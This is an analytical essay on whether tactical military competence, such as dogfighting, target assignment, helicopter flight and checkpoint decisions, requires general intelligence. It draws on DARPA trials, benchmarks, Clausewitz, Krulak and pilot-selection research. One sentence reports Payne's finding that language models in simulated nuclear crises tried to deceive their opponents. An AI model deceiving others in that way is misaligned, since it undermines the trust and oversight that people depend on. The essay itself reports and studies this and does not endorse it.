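# Whether fighting well at the tactical level requires general intelligence

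## The question and the terms it uses

Tactics is the part of war that happens inside a single engagement or mission, such as getting a fighter behind an opponent, bringing a helicopter in low over trees, or telling a tank from a tractor. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Saying "AI"* that weapons able to select and attack targets without human input at the time have existed for decades. People still disagree about whether a system built for one task can fight well at that task, or whether fighting well takes the broad, adaptable intelligence of a human pilot.

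Two events show why the disagreement persists. In August 2020 a program from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5-0 in simulated dogfights, according to *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that in October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave high-level directives to a YFQ-44A, and the jet's own software carried them out. The YFQ-44A is a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters and follows their pilots' orders.

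The software of 2026 may still have lacked something a pilot has, but the contrast alone cannot establish this. Within days of the 5-0 result in 2020, Col. Dan Javorsek, who ran the contest for DARPA, described much the same division of labour, in which an AI agent would handle tactical tasks like dogfighting while the pilot supervised several aircraft and thought about the wider fight. An air force might keep a person in charge because the software cannot do the job, because commanders do not yet trust it, or because they want a person to answer for the outcome. Winning a duel is also a different task from running a mission.

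### Narrow, general and flexible

A narrow system can do one kind of task and needs rebuilding or retraining to do another. A chess program is the usual example. General intelligence is the ability to do many different kinds of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, by drawing on broad knowledge and reasoning. A human pilot can land in a crosswind, read a weather chart and guess why a wingman has gone quiet, all without retraining between tasks.

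Narrow and general intelligence differ by degree. LessWrong's *Narrow AI*, a short reference entry, places large language models well towards the general end because text covers so many subjects, though still short of a human. Wood and colleagues cite a much stricter definition from 1976, which requires artificial intelligence to have the same scope as the intelligence in human action. The stricter the definition of general intelligence, the easier it is to refute the claim that tactics requires it, because fewer machines qualify and a single tactically competent machine that doesn't qualify is a counterexample.

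Flexibility means performing well when conditions differ from those a system was designed or trained for. People often confuse it with generality, which is about the range of tasks a system can do. A robot lawnmower that copes with rain, steep banks and a football left on the grass is flexible but still narrow, because it can only mow lawns.

A system can also be general and yet poor at flying. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 41 language models records from real flights in light aircraft and asked them to predict the aircraft's next position and attitude. It also compared two of the models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, with programs made only for forecasting. The best forecaster had a mean absolute error (the average gap between prediction and record) of 7.01, while the two language models' errors ran from 11.28 to 13.59 depending on the model and the prompt. The gap widened in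 climb and approach, when height, speed and the aircraft's configuration change together. The forecasters, however, could not take instructions in words. Both language models are well behind those of late 2026, and predicting a flight path is only part of flying, so these figures illustrate the difference between generality and flying skill better than they measure today's gap.

Language models seem to do better when they do not have to fly the drone themselves. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports tests in which general-purpose models sent commands to a simulated drone's autopilot, a narrow system that kept the drone in the air. Most of the models completed the ordinary missions (take off, visit waypoints, survey an area, return) nearly every time, with five trials per mission in the main set.

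Consistency is another separate matter. In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on 73 emergency-procedure tasks from the handbooks of two aircraft types. The best model completed 72.6% of its runs both successfully and safely. Most failed runs met every critical goal but missed at least one lesser goal. The models left out steps that they had carried out in other runs of the same task, which a simple program working down a checklist would not do.

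### Bounded and open tasks

A task is bounded when people can write down its goal, the permitted actions and the relevant information in advance, as they can for sorting parcels by postcode. Looking after a small child for an afternoon is open, because no list made beforehand will cover everything the child might do. Whether a task is bounded has little to do with how difficult it is. Chess is bounded but very hard, and most adults can look after a child.

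Holding a set height and heading is close to the bounded end. "Full mission autonomy", as Wood and colleagues use the phrase, is much nearer the open end. The system receives a broad goal, then plans and carries out its own attack, and whoever sets the goal cannot list beforehand everything that will affect it. A commander can make an open task more bounded by fixing the area, the time and the kind of target, and exercise rules do the same for a practice fight. Javorsek, praising the program's win in 2020, called the contest a "limited environment".

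Air combat takes place either within visual range (WVR) or beyond visual range (BVR). In WVR combat, or dogfighting, the pilots can see each other, and the fight is a contest of position, speed and turning. In BVR combat, they fight at long distance with radar, data links and missiles, and each side may know little about where the other is or what it intends. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock WVR dogfights as routine for AI by September 2026, with BVR combat as the next step. BVR combat is not always open, though, because engineers choose and write down the scenarios used in tests. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports that Saab has already flown an AI agent in BVR scenarios on its Gripen E fighter.

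### Kinds of AI system

A rule-based system is a program that acts on conditions and responses written by people. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 18 degrees is a tiny example. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, describe how developers make a simulated fighter pilot this way. They interview experts, turn the answers into a model of how a pilot decides, and code it as a decision tree or a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed list of states and changes state when a condition holds. One rule might make the aircraft swerve if an enemy is in pursuit and close. In some versions, conditions can be partly true. If "in pursuit" scores 0.9 and "close" scores 0.4, the program takes the lower figure, 0.4, and swerves only if that passes a threshold. Developers can read the rules of such a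 system, but complex behaviour needs a great many states, and knowledge is lost between the expert and the code. Gorton and colleagues found that the simulated opponents in pilot training behave predictably, so instructors have to control much of what they do by hand.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. A child who picks up a video game without reading the manual learns in roughly this way. The usual mathematical form is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

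- a set of states S, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft
- a set of actions A, such as movements of the controls
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after an action
- a reward function R, which gives the score for taking an action in a state
- a discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count.

A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards, E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t)], where t counts the steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the program, so it improves as the program does. Wood and colleagues point out that a system that has played millions of simulated games can find moves no human would have had time to discover, and that the same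 process makes its behaviour hard to explain or predict.

The five parts also show how well this method suits bounded tasks. Before training starts, designers must define the states, the available actions and what earns a reward. If the reward covers shooting down the opponent, with no penalty for wasted fuel, nothing in the reward trains the program to save fuel. Designers can add objectives, and Gorton and colleagues describe methods for balancing several, but the designers must think of each one first.

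A general-purpose model is a large model, such as a language model, trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. The same chatbot can draft a letter to a landlord, explain a tax form and plan a week of meals without retraining. The user sets its task by writing a prompt, whereas the reward fixes a reinforcement-learning agent's task. People can still give a general-purpose model a narrow job. For example, the US Department of Defense's search tool GAMECHANGER, which Wood and colleagues describe as an application based on a language model, does little more than find and compare policy documents.

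### The argument that tactics needs general intelligence

The case runs in three steps.

1. Combat produces situations that nobody specified in advance.
2. Narrow systems do badly in such situations.
3. So narrow systems cannot be tactically competent.

The idea that combat can't be fully specified in advance rests mostly on the presence of an enemy. Wood and colleagues write that adversaries in war tend to change circumstances in ways that nobody foresaw and sometimes nobody could have. Their example is software that plans aircraft maintenance from past records, which will perform badly once the enemy has changed the pattern of use and will need at least some retraining. A War on the Rocks review of Kenneth Payne's book *I, Warbot* makes a related point, that no one can code every eventuality into a program, but the reviewer is writing about strategy and thinks AI excels at tactics. Anyone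 who uses this point against tactical systems has to show that a single engagement is also too varied to specify.

The complaint that narrow systems fail in unexpected situations is at least forty years old. When DARPA launched a large military AI programme in the 1980s, analysts warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984 that such systems "act inappropriately in unanticipated situations", according to Forecast International's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). They were describing the symbolic, rule-following AI of their day, so their warning may not apply to programs that learn, which need separate evidence. Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, then in charge of DARPA's air combat AI, said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the fog and friction of war, according to DARPA (2026).

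The argument is missing two things. The first is a threshold for how well a system must do to count as competent. Surprise defeats human pilots too, so they would also fail a standard that required success in every unforeseen situation. The second is a link to general intelligence, which appears in none of the three steps. To get from "narrow systems are not competent" to "general intelligence is required", one has to add that general intelligence can cope with the unforeseen and that nothing short of it can. The language models that forecast flight paths badly are a reason not to assume the first of these claims, and the lawnmower is a small reason to doubt the second.

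One of the three main ways to resist the argument is to say that some tactical tasks are bounded, so situations that nobody specified in advance seldom arise in them. Armed forces have long tried to make this true. Hudson Institute's *Treat AI as Intelligence, Not Technology* traces much military training to the industrial-era belief that high performance in combat comes from repeatability in cleanly defined tasks. But the enemy gains by acting in ways the task definition doesn't cover.

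Another is that varied training can cover much of the unforeseen. A situation that no designer listed may still resemble thousands that a program met in training, much as a driver who has practised on rain, gravel and snow will probably manage slush. Saab's agents build up simulated flying hours across varied scenarios for this kind of reason. How much this helps depends on the simulator. A program will learn nothing about decoys from a simulator that has none, however long it trains. Gorton and colleagues judged in 2024 that developing agents that can adapt while manoeuvring and handling weapons and sensors was still a significant challenge.

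One can also accept that combat is unpredictable and that narrow systems handle surprise badly, but argue that the flexibility can come from outside the machine. Commanders can supply some of it. In the October 2026 flight, the pilot gave broad tactical instructions and left the jet to work out how to carry them out, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Engineers can supply more between flights. Shield AI, whose software flew a group of CCAs on 26 October 2026, expects the air force eventually to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*.

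Help from outside has to arrive in time. An overnight software update is quick, but it comes too late for an aircraft already in a fight. An enemy can jam the radio links that carry orders, and Wood and colleagues describe Ukrainian firms selling modules that let a drone finish an attack on its own after losing the link. They also warn that a commander's mental load grows with the number of aircraft to direct, and that the human can become the bottleneck in faster fighting.

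### Two readings of "requires"

In the claim that tactics requires general intelligence, "requires" has two meanings, and people on both sides switch between them. It can mean that the machine itself must have general intelligence, or that someone in the organisation must have it, such as the pilot who gives the orders, the planner who chose the mission, or the engineer who chose the reward.

The claim is hard to deny on the organisational reading, at least for now, because every system described so far had people around it who set its task and judged the result. The reading is still useful because it draws attention to how a force divides work between people and machines. *Stop Saying "AI"* largely sets context aside to look at systems, but acknowledges that context usually matters more to whether a use is permissible. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), an article on the institutional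 setting of military automation, likewise observes that much of the debate treats the nature of war as fixed and concentrates on the automated weapons.

On the machine reading, the claim is much stronger and open to real dispute, and the three-step argument is meant to support it. The F-22 pilot's orders show only that the air force put general intelligence somewhere in the formation, so they are not evidence for the machine reading by themselves. The 5-0 result is evidence against that reading for one kind of fight. It is not evidence against the organisational reading, because people chose the fight, built the simulator and set the rules.

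In practice, the readings differ in how long the machine must fight without human help. A missile in its last ten seconds of flight needs no new orders if the person who fired it chose well. A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) that loses its communications link for an hour, over ground where the enemy has moved, can rely only on what its makers put into it before take-off.

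## Tactics and strategy

One common view is that machines should handle tactics and people should handle strategy, because a narrow system can fight an engagement well and only decisions about which engagements to fight, and why, need broad intelligence. This view is correct only if narrow systems can handle all of tactics but not strategy.

### Where the line comes from

In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz defined tactics as the theory of using armed forces in combat, and strategy as the theory of using combats for the object of the war. He held that a single combat extends as far as one person's command and lasts until the crisis of the fight has passed. How to take a hill is therefore a question of tactics, while whether the hill is worth a battle is a question of strategy.

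Tactics and strategy are easier to tell apart as kinds of decision than as kinds of event. In Clausewitz's example of a marching column, a commander makes a strategic choice by sending the troops along one side of a river because that is the side to fight on if a battle comes. Taking the ridge instead of the valley road, so that the troops are ready for an attack, is a tactical choice about the same march. Clausewitz admitted that some activities, such as preparing to cross a river at several points, fit under either heading. He meant the distinction as an aid to clear thinking and thought it pedantic to expect direct effects from it on the battlefield, but people who use it to decide which jobs to give to machines do expect such effects.

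Modern armed forces usually divide war into three levels. The tactical level covers battles and engagements, the operational level covers the campaigns that connect them, and the strategic level covers national objectives. According to Military Review, the US Army's professional journal, the Soviet officer Aleksandr Svechin proposed the operational level in the 1920s, and the US Army adopted it in 1982. In US doctrine, the levels have no fixed boundaries.

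Some officers doubt that the levels of war correspond to different skills. *Pick a Level. Any Level* accepts that military operations come in different sizes, nested inside one another, but argues that officers at every level do much the same work, which is to understand the situation, turn intentions into tasks and keep their commander's trust. If so, there is little reason to expect that moving from one level to the next requires a new kind of intelligence. The essay offers thin evidence for this. It mainly remarks that graduates of advanced planning courses generally cannot describe the special skill they acquired, but people often have skills they can't describe.

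### The case for machines in tactics only

Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, set out a version of the view in *I, Warbot* (2021). In *Warbots*, a review of the book for War on the Rocks, Salisbury (2021) summarizes Payne's advice as using AI "in tactics, not in strategy". Payne's reasoning draws on the work of Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist who divided creativity into three kinds.

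Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing style or set of rules, as when a chess player makes a strong move that nobody has tried. Combinatorial creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a poet compares a marriage to a long sea voyage. Transformational creativity changes the style itself, as composers did when they stopped writing music in a home key. The National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010) describes ideas produced this way as ones that the person could not have had within the old way of thinking.

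Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Machines have excellent exploratory creativity, because they can search a defined set of options much faster than people can.
2. Machines have no transformational creativity.
3. Tactical tasks can be done well without transformational creativity.
4. Strategic tasks cannot.
5. So armed forces should use machines for tactics and leave strategy to people.

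Salisbury supports the fourth step by pointing out that strategic decisions involve ethics, emotion and other people's unpredictability. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute, Payne said that strategy raises the questions of what the enemy is thinking, how hard the enemy will fight to keep what it has, and what one's own side wants.

The second step fits poorly with Boden's own position. Boden (2009) wrote in *Computer Models of Creativity* that AI can model all three kinds of creativity, in some cases with impressive results. Boden considered whether computers could "really" be creative a philosophical question with no clear answer. A military planner can leave that question open, because a new plan that works is just as useful either way.

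Salisbury illustrates the second step with a chess program that would be useless at Go. This shows that the program lacks generality, not that it lacks transformational creativity. A chess master who has never learned Go is equally useless at it, but might still change how everyone plays chess. The illustration also comes from a time when narrow programs were the obvious examples of AI. Payne has since reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that language models in simulated nuclear crises tried to deceive their opponents and reasoned about their opponents' thinking.

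Payne's own advice makes the third step look doubtful. Salisbury lists three rules Payne proposes for warbots, and thinks machines need such constraints even when armed forces keep them to tactics. One rule requires a warbot to understand its commander's intentions and work creatively to achieve them. In the Carnegie Council interview, Payne also said commanders do not always know exactly what they want a machine to do. They load its rules of engagement (the orders on when it may use force) and send it off, then change their minds as the fight develops. With a human subordinate, a commander can at least use empathy to guess how the person will react. These problems arise within a single mission.

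Payne also put the limit higher than Salisbury's summary suggests. In the interview, Payne thought it entirely plausible that a machine might connect tactical actions into a campaign, for example by bringing up reserves. Payne wanted a "firebreak", a point where people take over, somewhere between the operational and strategic levels, but said it was not clear where. Even above that point, Payne expected machines to help people think, much as some chess players consult a program before they move.

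### Level against boundedness

Salisbury trusts machines with tactics because they do well at specific tasks with defined inputs and can search for the best move once they are given the rules. These are reasons to trust machines with bounded tasks, whatever the level of war. The table below separates level from boundedness and gives an example of each combination.

| | Bounded | Open |
|---|---|---|
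| **Tactical** | Intercepting a missile | A platoon searching a village |
| **Strategic** | Assigning forces to a fixed target list | Bargaining over the end of a war |

Intercepting a missile is difficult and leaves very little time, but the task is easy to describe. The defender wants to destroy the missile before it lands, can choose which interceptor to launch and when, and works mostly from the missile's position and speed. This assumes that someone has already identified the object as a missile.

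A platoon of thirty or so soldiers searching a village is also working at the tactical level. The soldiers want to find hidden weapons without turning the village against them, and they may have to trade one aim off against the other. A locked door may hide rifles or a frightened family, and a man who runs may be a fighter or a father looking for his son. No one writing the orders can list in advance everything that will matter.

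For Clausewitz, assigning forces to targets is part of strategy, because strategy covers when, where and with what forces to fight. Once someone has listed the targets, though, the assignment can be calculated. If target j has value v_j and squadron i has probability p_ij of destroying it, the planner wants the pairing of squadrons and targets with the highest total of v_j × p_ij.

For example, suppose a bridge is worth 10 and a fuel depot is worth 6. Squadron A has a 0.9 chance of destroying the bridge and a 0.8 chance of destroying the depot. Squadron B's chances are 0.7 and 0.3.

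- If A attacks the bridge and B the depot, the expected value is 9 + 1.8 = 10.8.
- If B attacks the bridge and A the depot, it is 7 + 4.8 = 11.8.

The best plan may send the better squadron to the less valuable target, which a planner in a hurry might miss. With ten squadrons and ten targets there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, and an ordinary computer can find the best one almost at once, without any information about why the war is being fought.

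A defender of Salisbury's view could fairly object that the difficult, strategic work lay in choosing the targets and deciding that the bridge was worth 10. But if no bounded task counts as strategy, then "strategy is open" is true by definition, and we learn nothing about machines from it.

People may also treat a strategic question as bounded when it isn't. Salisbury describes a computer model called VRYAN, which the KGB developed in 1979 to warn of an American nuclear strike. It processed data on more than 40,000 measures, but whether a strike was coming depended partly on what American leaders intended, which the KGB could not enter as a number.

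Bargaining over the end of a war is open in almost every respect. Each side hides what it would settle for, and both may change their aims during the talks. Someone may propose an option that nobody has considered, such as a neutral zone guarded by a third country.

There is some evidence that machines can help judge what an opponent intends, which was on Payne's list of things that are hard for machines. *Will machines make strategy?*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, describes a test in which a language model with no knowledge of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was asked how probable an invasion was. In nine of ten attempts the model rated one "likely", a term that British intelligence assessments use for roughly 60 to 79 per cent. It based this partly on President Putin's personality, including a sensitivity to slights. This is a single case, and the person asking already knew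 the outcome and could choose the question accordingly. Forecasting an invasion is also easier than negotiating a peace.

If narrow systems were limited to the tactical level, they should manage both tactical tasks in the table and neither strategic one. If they are limited to bounded tasks, they should be able to intercept missiles and assign forces to a target list, but struggle with the village search and the peace talks. The two views disagree only about the village search and the target list, and boundedness looks like the better guide to both. A program that intercepts missiles superbly can't help the platoon search the village, and assigning forces to the target list is a routine calculation.

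The size of a decision is therefore different from how open it is. The advice to use narrow systems "in tactics, not in strategy" is good only as far as tactical tasks happen to be bounded and strategic ones open. Engineers can hope to build a narrow system for a bounded task, but the system may not be good, and a general-purpose model may still do some open tasks well.

### The strategic corporal

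Gen. Charles Krulak, then head of the US Marine Corps, thought situations like the invented village search would become normal, though a defender of the tactics-only view might call the example unusual. *The Strategic Corporal* (Krulak, 1999) tells the fictional story of Corporal Hernandez, who leads a squad guarding a checkpoint near a food distribution point in a central African city.

At nine in the morning, the squad has clear orders to let nobody with a weapon pass and to treat anyone with an automatic weapon as hostile. Half an hour later, two rival militias are closing in, the crowd is throwing rocks, and someone has shot down a relief organisation's helicopter a few blocks away. Gunmen with automatic weapons then push a truck up against the barricade, with a television crew behind them.

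Under the rules, the gunmen are hostile, but Hernandez does not fire because a gunfight would probably kill civilians and endanger the relief mission. He keeps a lookout on a nearby roof and radios the neighbouring force, which has sent medics to the crash without knowing that a militia is heading there. The squad's lieutenant arrives with more Marines and a respected local mediator, who calms the crowd through a bullhorn. The gunmen leave.

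A program that had only the written rules would have had permission to shoot at the worst moment. Its designers could add a rule against firing near crowds, but militias would soon learn to bring a crowd with them. Krulak wrote the story to make a point, so it shows that such a situation is possible but not how common it is. He did say that the mission resembled many real ones, citing the American experience in Somalia.

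Krulak responded by broadening the education of junior Marines. Defense One's *Want to Understand the Future of War?* (2018) describes how the Marines lengthened initial training by ten days and taught more history, ethics and tactical decision-making. This is good evidence that an experienced commander responsible for corporals thought their job needed wide abilities, but it can't rule out that a narrower set would be enough.

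Krulak wrote that what Hernandez did in those few minutes could have strategic implications, but it is less clear whether this makes holding a checkpoint a strategic task.

If a task's level depends on its effects, the corporal's choice is strategic, since the whole mission may depend on it. But then nobody could tell the level of a task until its consequences were known, and a shot that was tactical in an empty street would be strategic in front of a camera. Nor could any evidence count against the claim that machines can handle tactics, because people could reclassify each serious tactical failure as a strategic one.

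It makes more sense to classify a task as tactical or strategic by what the person is deciding. Hernandez is deciding how to hold one road junction for a few minutes, while other people decide whether the Marines should be in the country and which warlord they should deal with. On this account, the corporal has a tactical task with strategic effects. This is also closer to Clausewitz, who called a matter tactical if it concerned the form of a fight and strategic if it concerned the use of the fight.

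Hernandez's task is awkward for the tactics-only view because it is tactical, yet doing it well requires understanding a political purpose that other people chose and judging what would damage it. A follower of Clausewitz might reply that the act is both tactical and strategic, like the march along the river. That would preserve the distinction between tactics and strategy, but the distinction would no longer separate work for machines from work for people.

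A task can have serious consequences and still be bounded. Interception is a bounded task, but a crew that mistakes an airliner for an attacker and shoots it down can cause an international crisis.

The Modern War Institute's *Krulak Revisited*, by the National Guard officer Franklin Annis, offers some evidence on how often junior soldiers' acts change the course of a war. Annis reports a study by Col. Thomas Feltey of four notorious crimes by American soldiers, from the My Lai massacre in Vietnam to the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. By this account, only Abu Ghraib had a major strategic effect. This is surprising for My Lai, which fed opposition to the Vietnam War at home. Since all four cases were crimes, they also provide little evidence of how often a conscientious soldier faces a decision like the one in Krulak's story.

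Annis argues that Abu Ghraib made commanders afraid of what junior leaders might do, and that they responded with closer supervision and more restrictions. Such restrictions make a task more bounded, but they also leave a corporal less free to act when the orders don't fit the situation. Krulak wanted to increase that freedom.

### Why the line is still a useful guide

People who want to keep the distinction between tactics and strategy can accept all this and make the more modest claim that most tactical tasks are more bounded than most strategic ones, even if a task's level is not itself what limits a narrow system. If so, a planner who knows only that a task is tactical has some reason to expect that a machine could do it.

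Clausewitz gives the best grounds for thinking that fighting well at the tactical level may not require general intelligence. He observed that people in the lower ranks deal with a narrower range of events, have fewer aims and means to choose between, and work with clearer facts, because most of them are in plain sight. The difficulties grow with rank and are greatest for the commander-in-chief. He concluded that it is easier to lay down rules for conducting a battle than for deciding what to do with the result. *The Clausewitzian Ideal and Its Implications* explains that this is why he thought a prescriptive code could represent tactics accurately. People who build rule-based systems need something very like that code.

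Feedback is also faster in tactics than in strategy. According to Military Strategy Magazine, causes and effects are more closely linked in tactics, and routine situations often recur. Both features suit reinforcement learning, which needs a clear score and many attempts. A dogfight can be over in minutes, usually with an obvious winner, and a simulator can run it a million times. A war happens once and may last for years, and even afterward historians may disagree about which decision caused the defeat.

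Clausewitz compared tactics to mowing a field and strategy to felling large trees. A good scythe cuts most stalks well enough without the mower examining each one, but a woodcutter has to place the axe according to the shape of each tree. Routine methods, which Clausewitz thought unavoidable in war, are like the scythe. They suit the average case, so they work best where there are many similar cases.

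But Clausewitz thought that how far a method could apply depended on "things", meaning the nature of the work, rather than on rank itself. The chapter's worst example of a method kept too long comes from the battlefield. In 1806, several Prussian generals fighting Napoleon's army around Jena ruined their own army by attacking in the oblique order, a formation in which one strengthened wing strikes first. The formation had served Frederick the Great well decades earlier, but the generals did not notice that conditions had changed.

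The claim about lower ranks also describes the armies of Clausewitz's time, in which most soldiers fought in close formation under an officer's direct supervision. Krulak expected small units to work far from senior officers, among civilians and in front of cameras. The link between level and boundedness therefore depends on the period and the kind of fighting. It is probably closer in the air than on the ground, because a pilot in a duel has one opponent and a plain aim, whereas Hernandez had to consider a crowd, two militias and a film crew.

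## Flying the aircraft: the case of the helicopter

Flying an aircraft is a separate ability from fighting in it. A skilled crop-dusting pilot, for example, may know nothing about combat. Flying should be the easier of the two for narrow systems, because its aims are simple to state. Helicopters are a demanding test because they are among the hardest aircraft to control.

### Why helicopters are hard to fly

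A light aeroplane in level flight tends to steady itself after a gust. A hovering helicopter doesn't. If a gust pushes it to one side, it starts to tilt and drift, and the movement grows unless the pilot corrects it. Hovering is a little like balancing a broom on an open palm. The pilot has four controls for the job:

- The collective lever changes the angle of all the main rotor blades together, which raises or lowers the thrust.
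- Moving the cyclic stick forward or back tips the nose down or up.
- Moving the cyclic stick left or right rolls the helicopter to that side.
- The pedals change the thrust of the tail rotor, which swings the nose left or right.

When a helicopter pilot moves one control, the others need adjusting too. Raising the collective to climb increases drag on the blades, so the engine works harder and the body starts to twist in the opposite direction to the rotor. The pilot presses a pedal to stop the twist, but the extra thrust from the tail pushes the helicopter sideways. Moving the cyclic stops the drift by tilting the rotor, which reduces lift, so the pilot has to raise the collective again.

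A helicopter's aerodynamics are also hard to model. The same blade angle gives more lift in forward flight than in a hover, and the rotor disturbs the air it flies through. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) point out in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* that no textbook model accurately predicts a helicopter's behaviour from its dimensions and specifications, although such models exist for most fixed-wing aircraft. Engineers have to learn at least part of the model from flight data.

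### What predicts who will learn to fly

People find flying hard too, which has suggested the argument that because pilots need broad ability and long training, a machine that flies must also need broad ability. Air forces have collected evidence on whether pilots need broad ability for about a century, because training people who then fail is expensive. *Pilot Selection Methods* (Carretta and Ree, 2000), a review for the US Air Force, quotes estimates of $50,000 to $80,000 for each trainee who dropped out.

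General cognitive ability, or g, is what a person's scores on many different mental tests have in common. Psychologists measure how well a test predicts success in pilot training with a correlation, which is 0 if the test is useless and 1 if it predicts perfectly. The square of the correlation is the share of the differences in trainees' success that the test accounts for, so a test with a correlation of .34 accounts for about 12% of them.

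Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, give similar figures. Carretta and Ree summarize two of them, which cover some of the same studies. Hunter and Burke (1994) pooled 68 studies, with 2,792 to 52,153 people for each kind of test, and Martinussen (1996) pooled 50, with 3,736 to 17,900. The third, Almamari's *Multiple Test Batteries as Predictors for Pilot Performance*, pooled 118 samples from 89 studies.

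| Predictor | Hunter and Burke | Martinussen | Almamari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of flying work | .34 | – | .34 |
| Earlier flying experience | – | .30 | – |
| Coordination and movement | .32 | .24 | .17 |
| General ability | .13 | .16 | .18 |

Hunter and Burke's coordination figure is for gross dexterity, and their figure for fine dexterity was only .10. Even so, general ability is a much weaker predictor than a short trial of the job itself. Canada's air force built a selection test around such a trial. Applicants spent five one-hour sessions in a simple simulator, and in a sample of 172, their scores correlated .47 with passing the first flying course.

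Carretta and Ree think, with good reason, that these figures understate the importance of general ability. The studies could only follow people whom an air force had already accepted, mostly graduates who had done well in tests. Similarly, height does little to predict who scores the most points among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall. Across ordinary jobs, after corrections for effects like this, g correlates about .51 with performance, close to the .54 for work-sample tests.

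Evidence on working combat pilots is scarcer. Carretta, Perry and Ree (1996) studied situational awareness, a pilot's grasp of what is happening around the aircraft, in 171 F-15 pilots. Supervisors and fellow pilots rated them on items as varied as communication, operating the aircraft's systems and beyond-visual-range tactics. A single factor accounted for 92.5% of the variation in ratings, so pilots who scored well on one item tended to score well on all. Hours flown in the F-15 predicted the ratings best, and tests of general ability added some predictive power after the researchers controlled for hours. The single factor may reflect one broad skill behind good flying, or raters who admire a pilot may give high marks for everything.

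### Why a human correlation says little about machines

Even if the corrected figures are right and general ability matters a good deal, it doesn't follow that a machine needs it. Everyone in these studies has general intelligence, and the correlations compare people who have more of it with people who have somewhat less. The studies therefore can't show whether something without it could fly.

General ability also predicts how quickly people learn from a limited number of lessons, which is all an air force can give. But a program can practise in a simulator for as long as the computer runs, and an engineer can work out part of the answer on paper. People who reason well also tend to be good at arithmetic, but a pocket calculator does arithmetic without any reasoning ability.

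Some of what the tests predict is how well students learn aviation theory. In *Predicting Commercial Pilot Training Performance*, Martinussen, Lang-Ree and colleagues followed 188 students on a Norwegian university course that accepts about 9% of applicants. The students' total test score correlated between .27 and .38 with their results in aviation theory exams, but only -.22 with the extra flying hours they needed (the figure is negative because students with higher scores tended to need fewer). A pilot has to learn air law, weather and radio procedure as well as how to move the controls, but a program that only moves the controls doesn't have to learn those subjects.

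The low correlations in the table don't show that flying takes little general intelligence, for the same reason that basketball statistics don't show that height is unimportant.

### Expert pilots and deliberate reasoning

Another way to learn what flying requires is to ask how skilled pilots do it. Two brothers at Berkeley, the mathematician Stuart Dreyfus and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, tried this with money from the US Air Force. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill*, drew on interviews with pilots and on flight manuals to describe how a learner changes:

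1. A novice follows rules about things anyone could recognise, such as an instrument reading or the angle of the horizon.
2. A competent pilot recognises patterns that take experience to see, such as being close to a stall, and knows guidelines for correcting them.
3. A proficient pilot sees the whole situation in the light of a goal. When the goal is to land, the aircraft's position on the approach stands out, and the hills beyond the runway don't matter until the pilot considers breaking off the landing.
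4. An expert has met so many situations that each one brings the right response to mind without any working out.
5. A master is an expert who at times becomes so absorbed in the task that even self-monitoring stops.

Expert pilots told the brothers that they no longer felt they were operating an aeroplane. They were simply flying, and they flew worse if they stopped to think about what they were doing.

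If the brothers are right, pilots need deliberate reasoning while learning and mostly drop it once they are good. This would weaken the argument from human pilots, because the best flying would involve the least of the step-by-step thought that people associate with intelligence. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, keep the claim but limit it to times "when things are proceeding normally", which excludes emergencies such as an engine fire.

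The model is less favorable to machines than it first appears, though. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that skill rests on remembered concrete cases, and they saw no experimental evidence that the brain turns those cases into abstract rules. On this view, a program that follows written rules would stay a novice forever. In one of their supporting examples, seven of 24 people solved a logic puzzle that used arbitrary symbols, but 22 solved the same puzzle when it was about sealed envelopes and postage stamps.

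A weakness of their method is that pilots can describe what flying feels like but not what their brains are doing. Very fast unconscious calculation might feel the same as no calculation at all. The brothers defended using such reports by arguing that laboratory tasks are too artificial to bring out real skill.

### Teaching a helicopter by demonstration

A research group at Stanford University saw something like the novice stage in a machine. Andrew Ng, Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and others worked with radio-controlled competition helicopters about 1.4 metres long and around 5 kilograms in weight. By 2004, Ng and colleagues had a program that could make a helicopter hover upside down. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) then reported the first autonomous flips, rolls and funnels on a real helicopter of this kind.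 In a funnel, the helicopter flies sideways in a circle with its nose or tail pointing at the centre.

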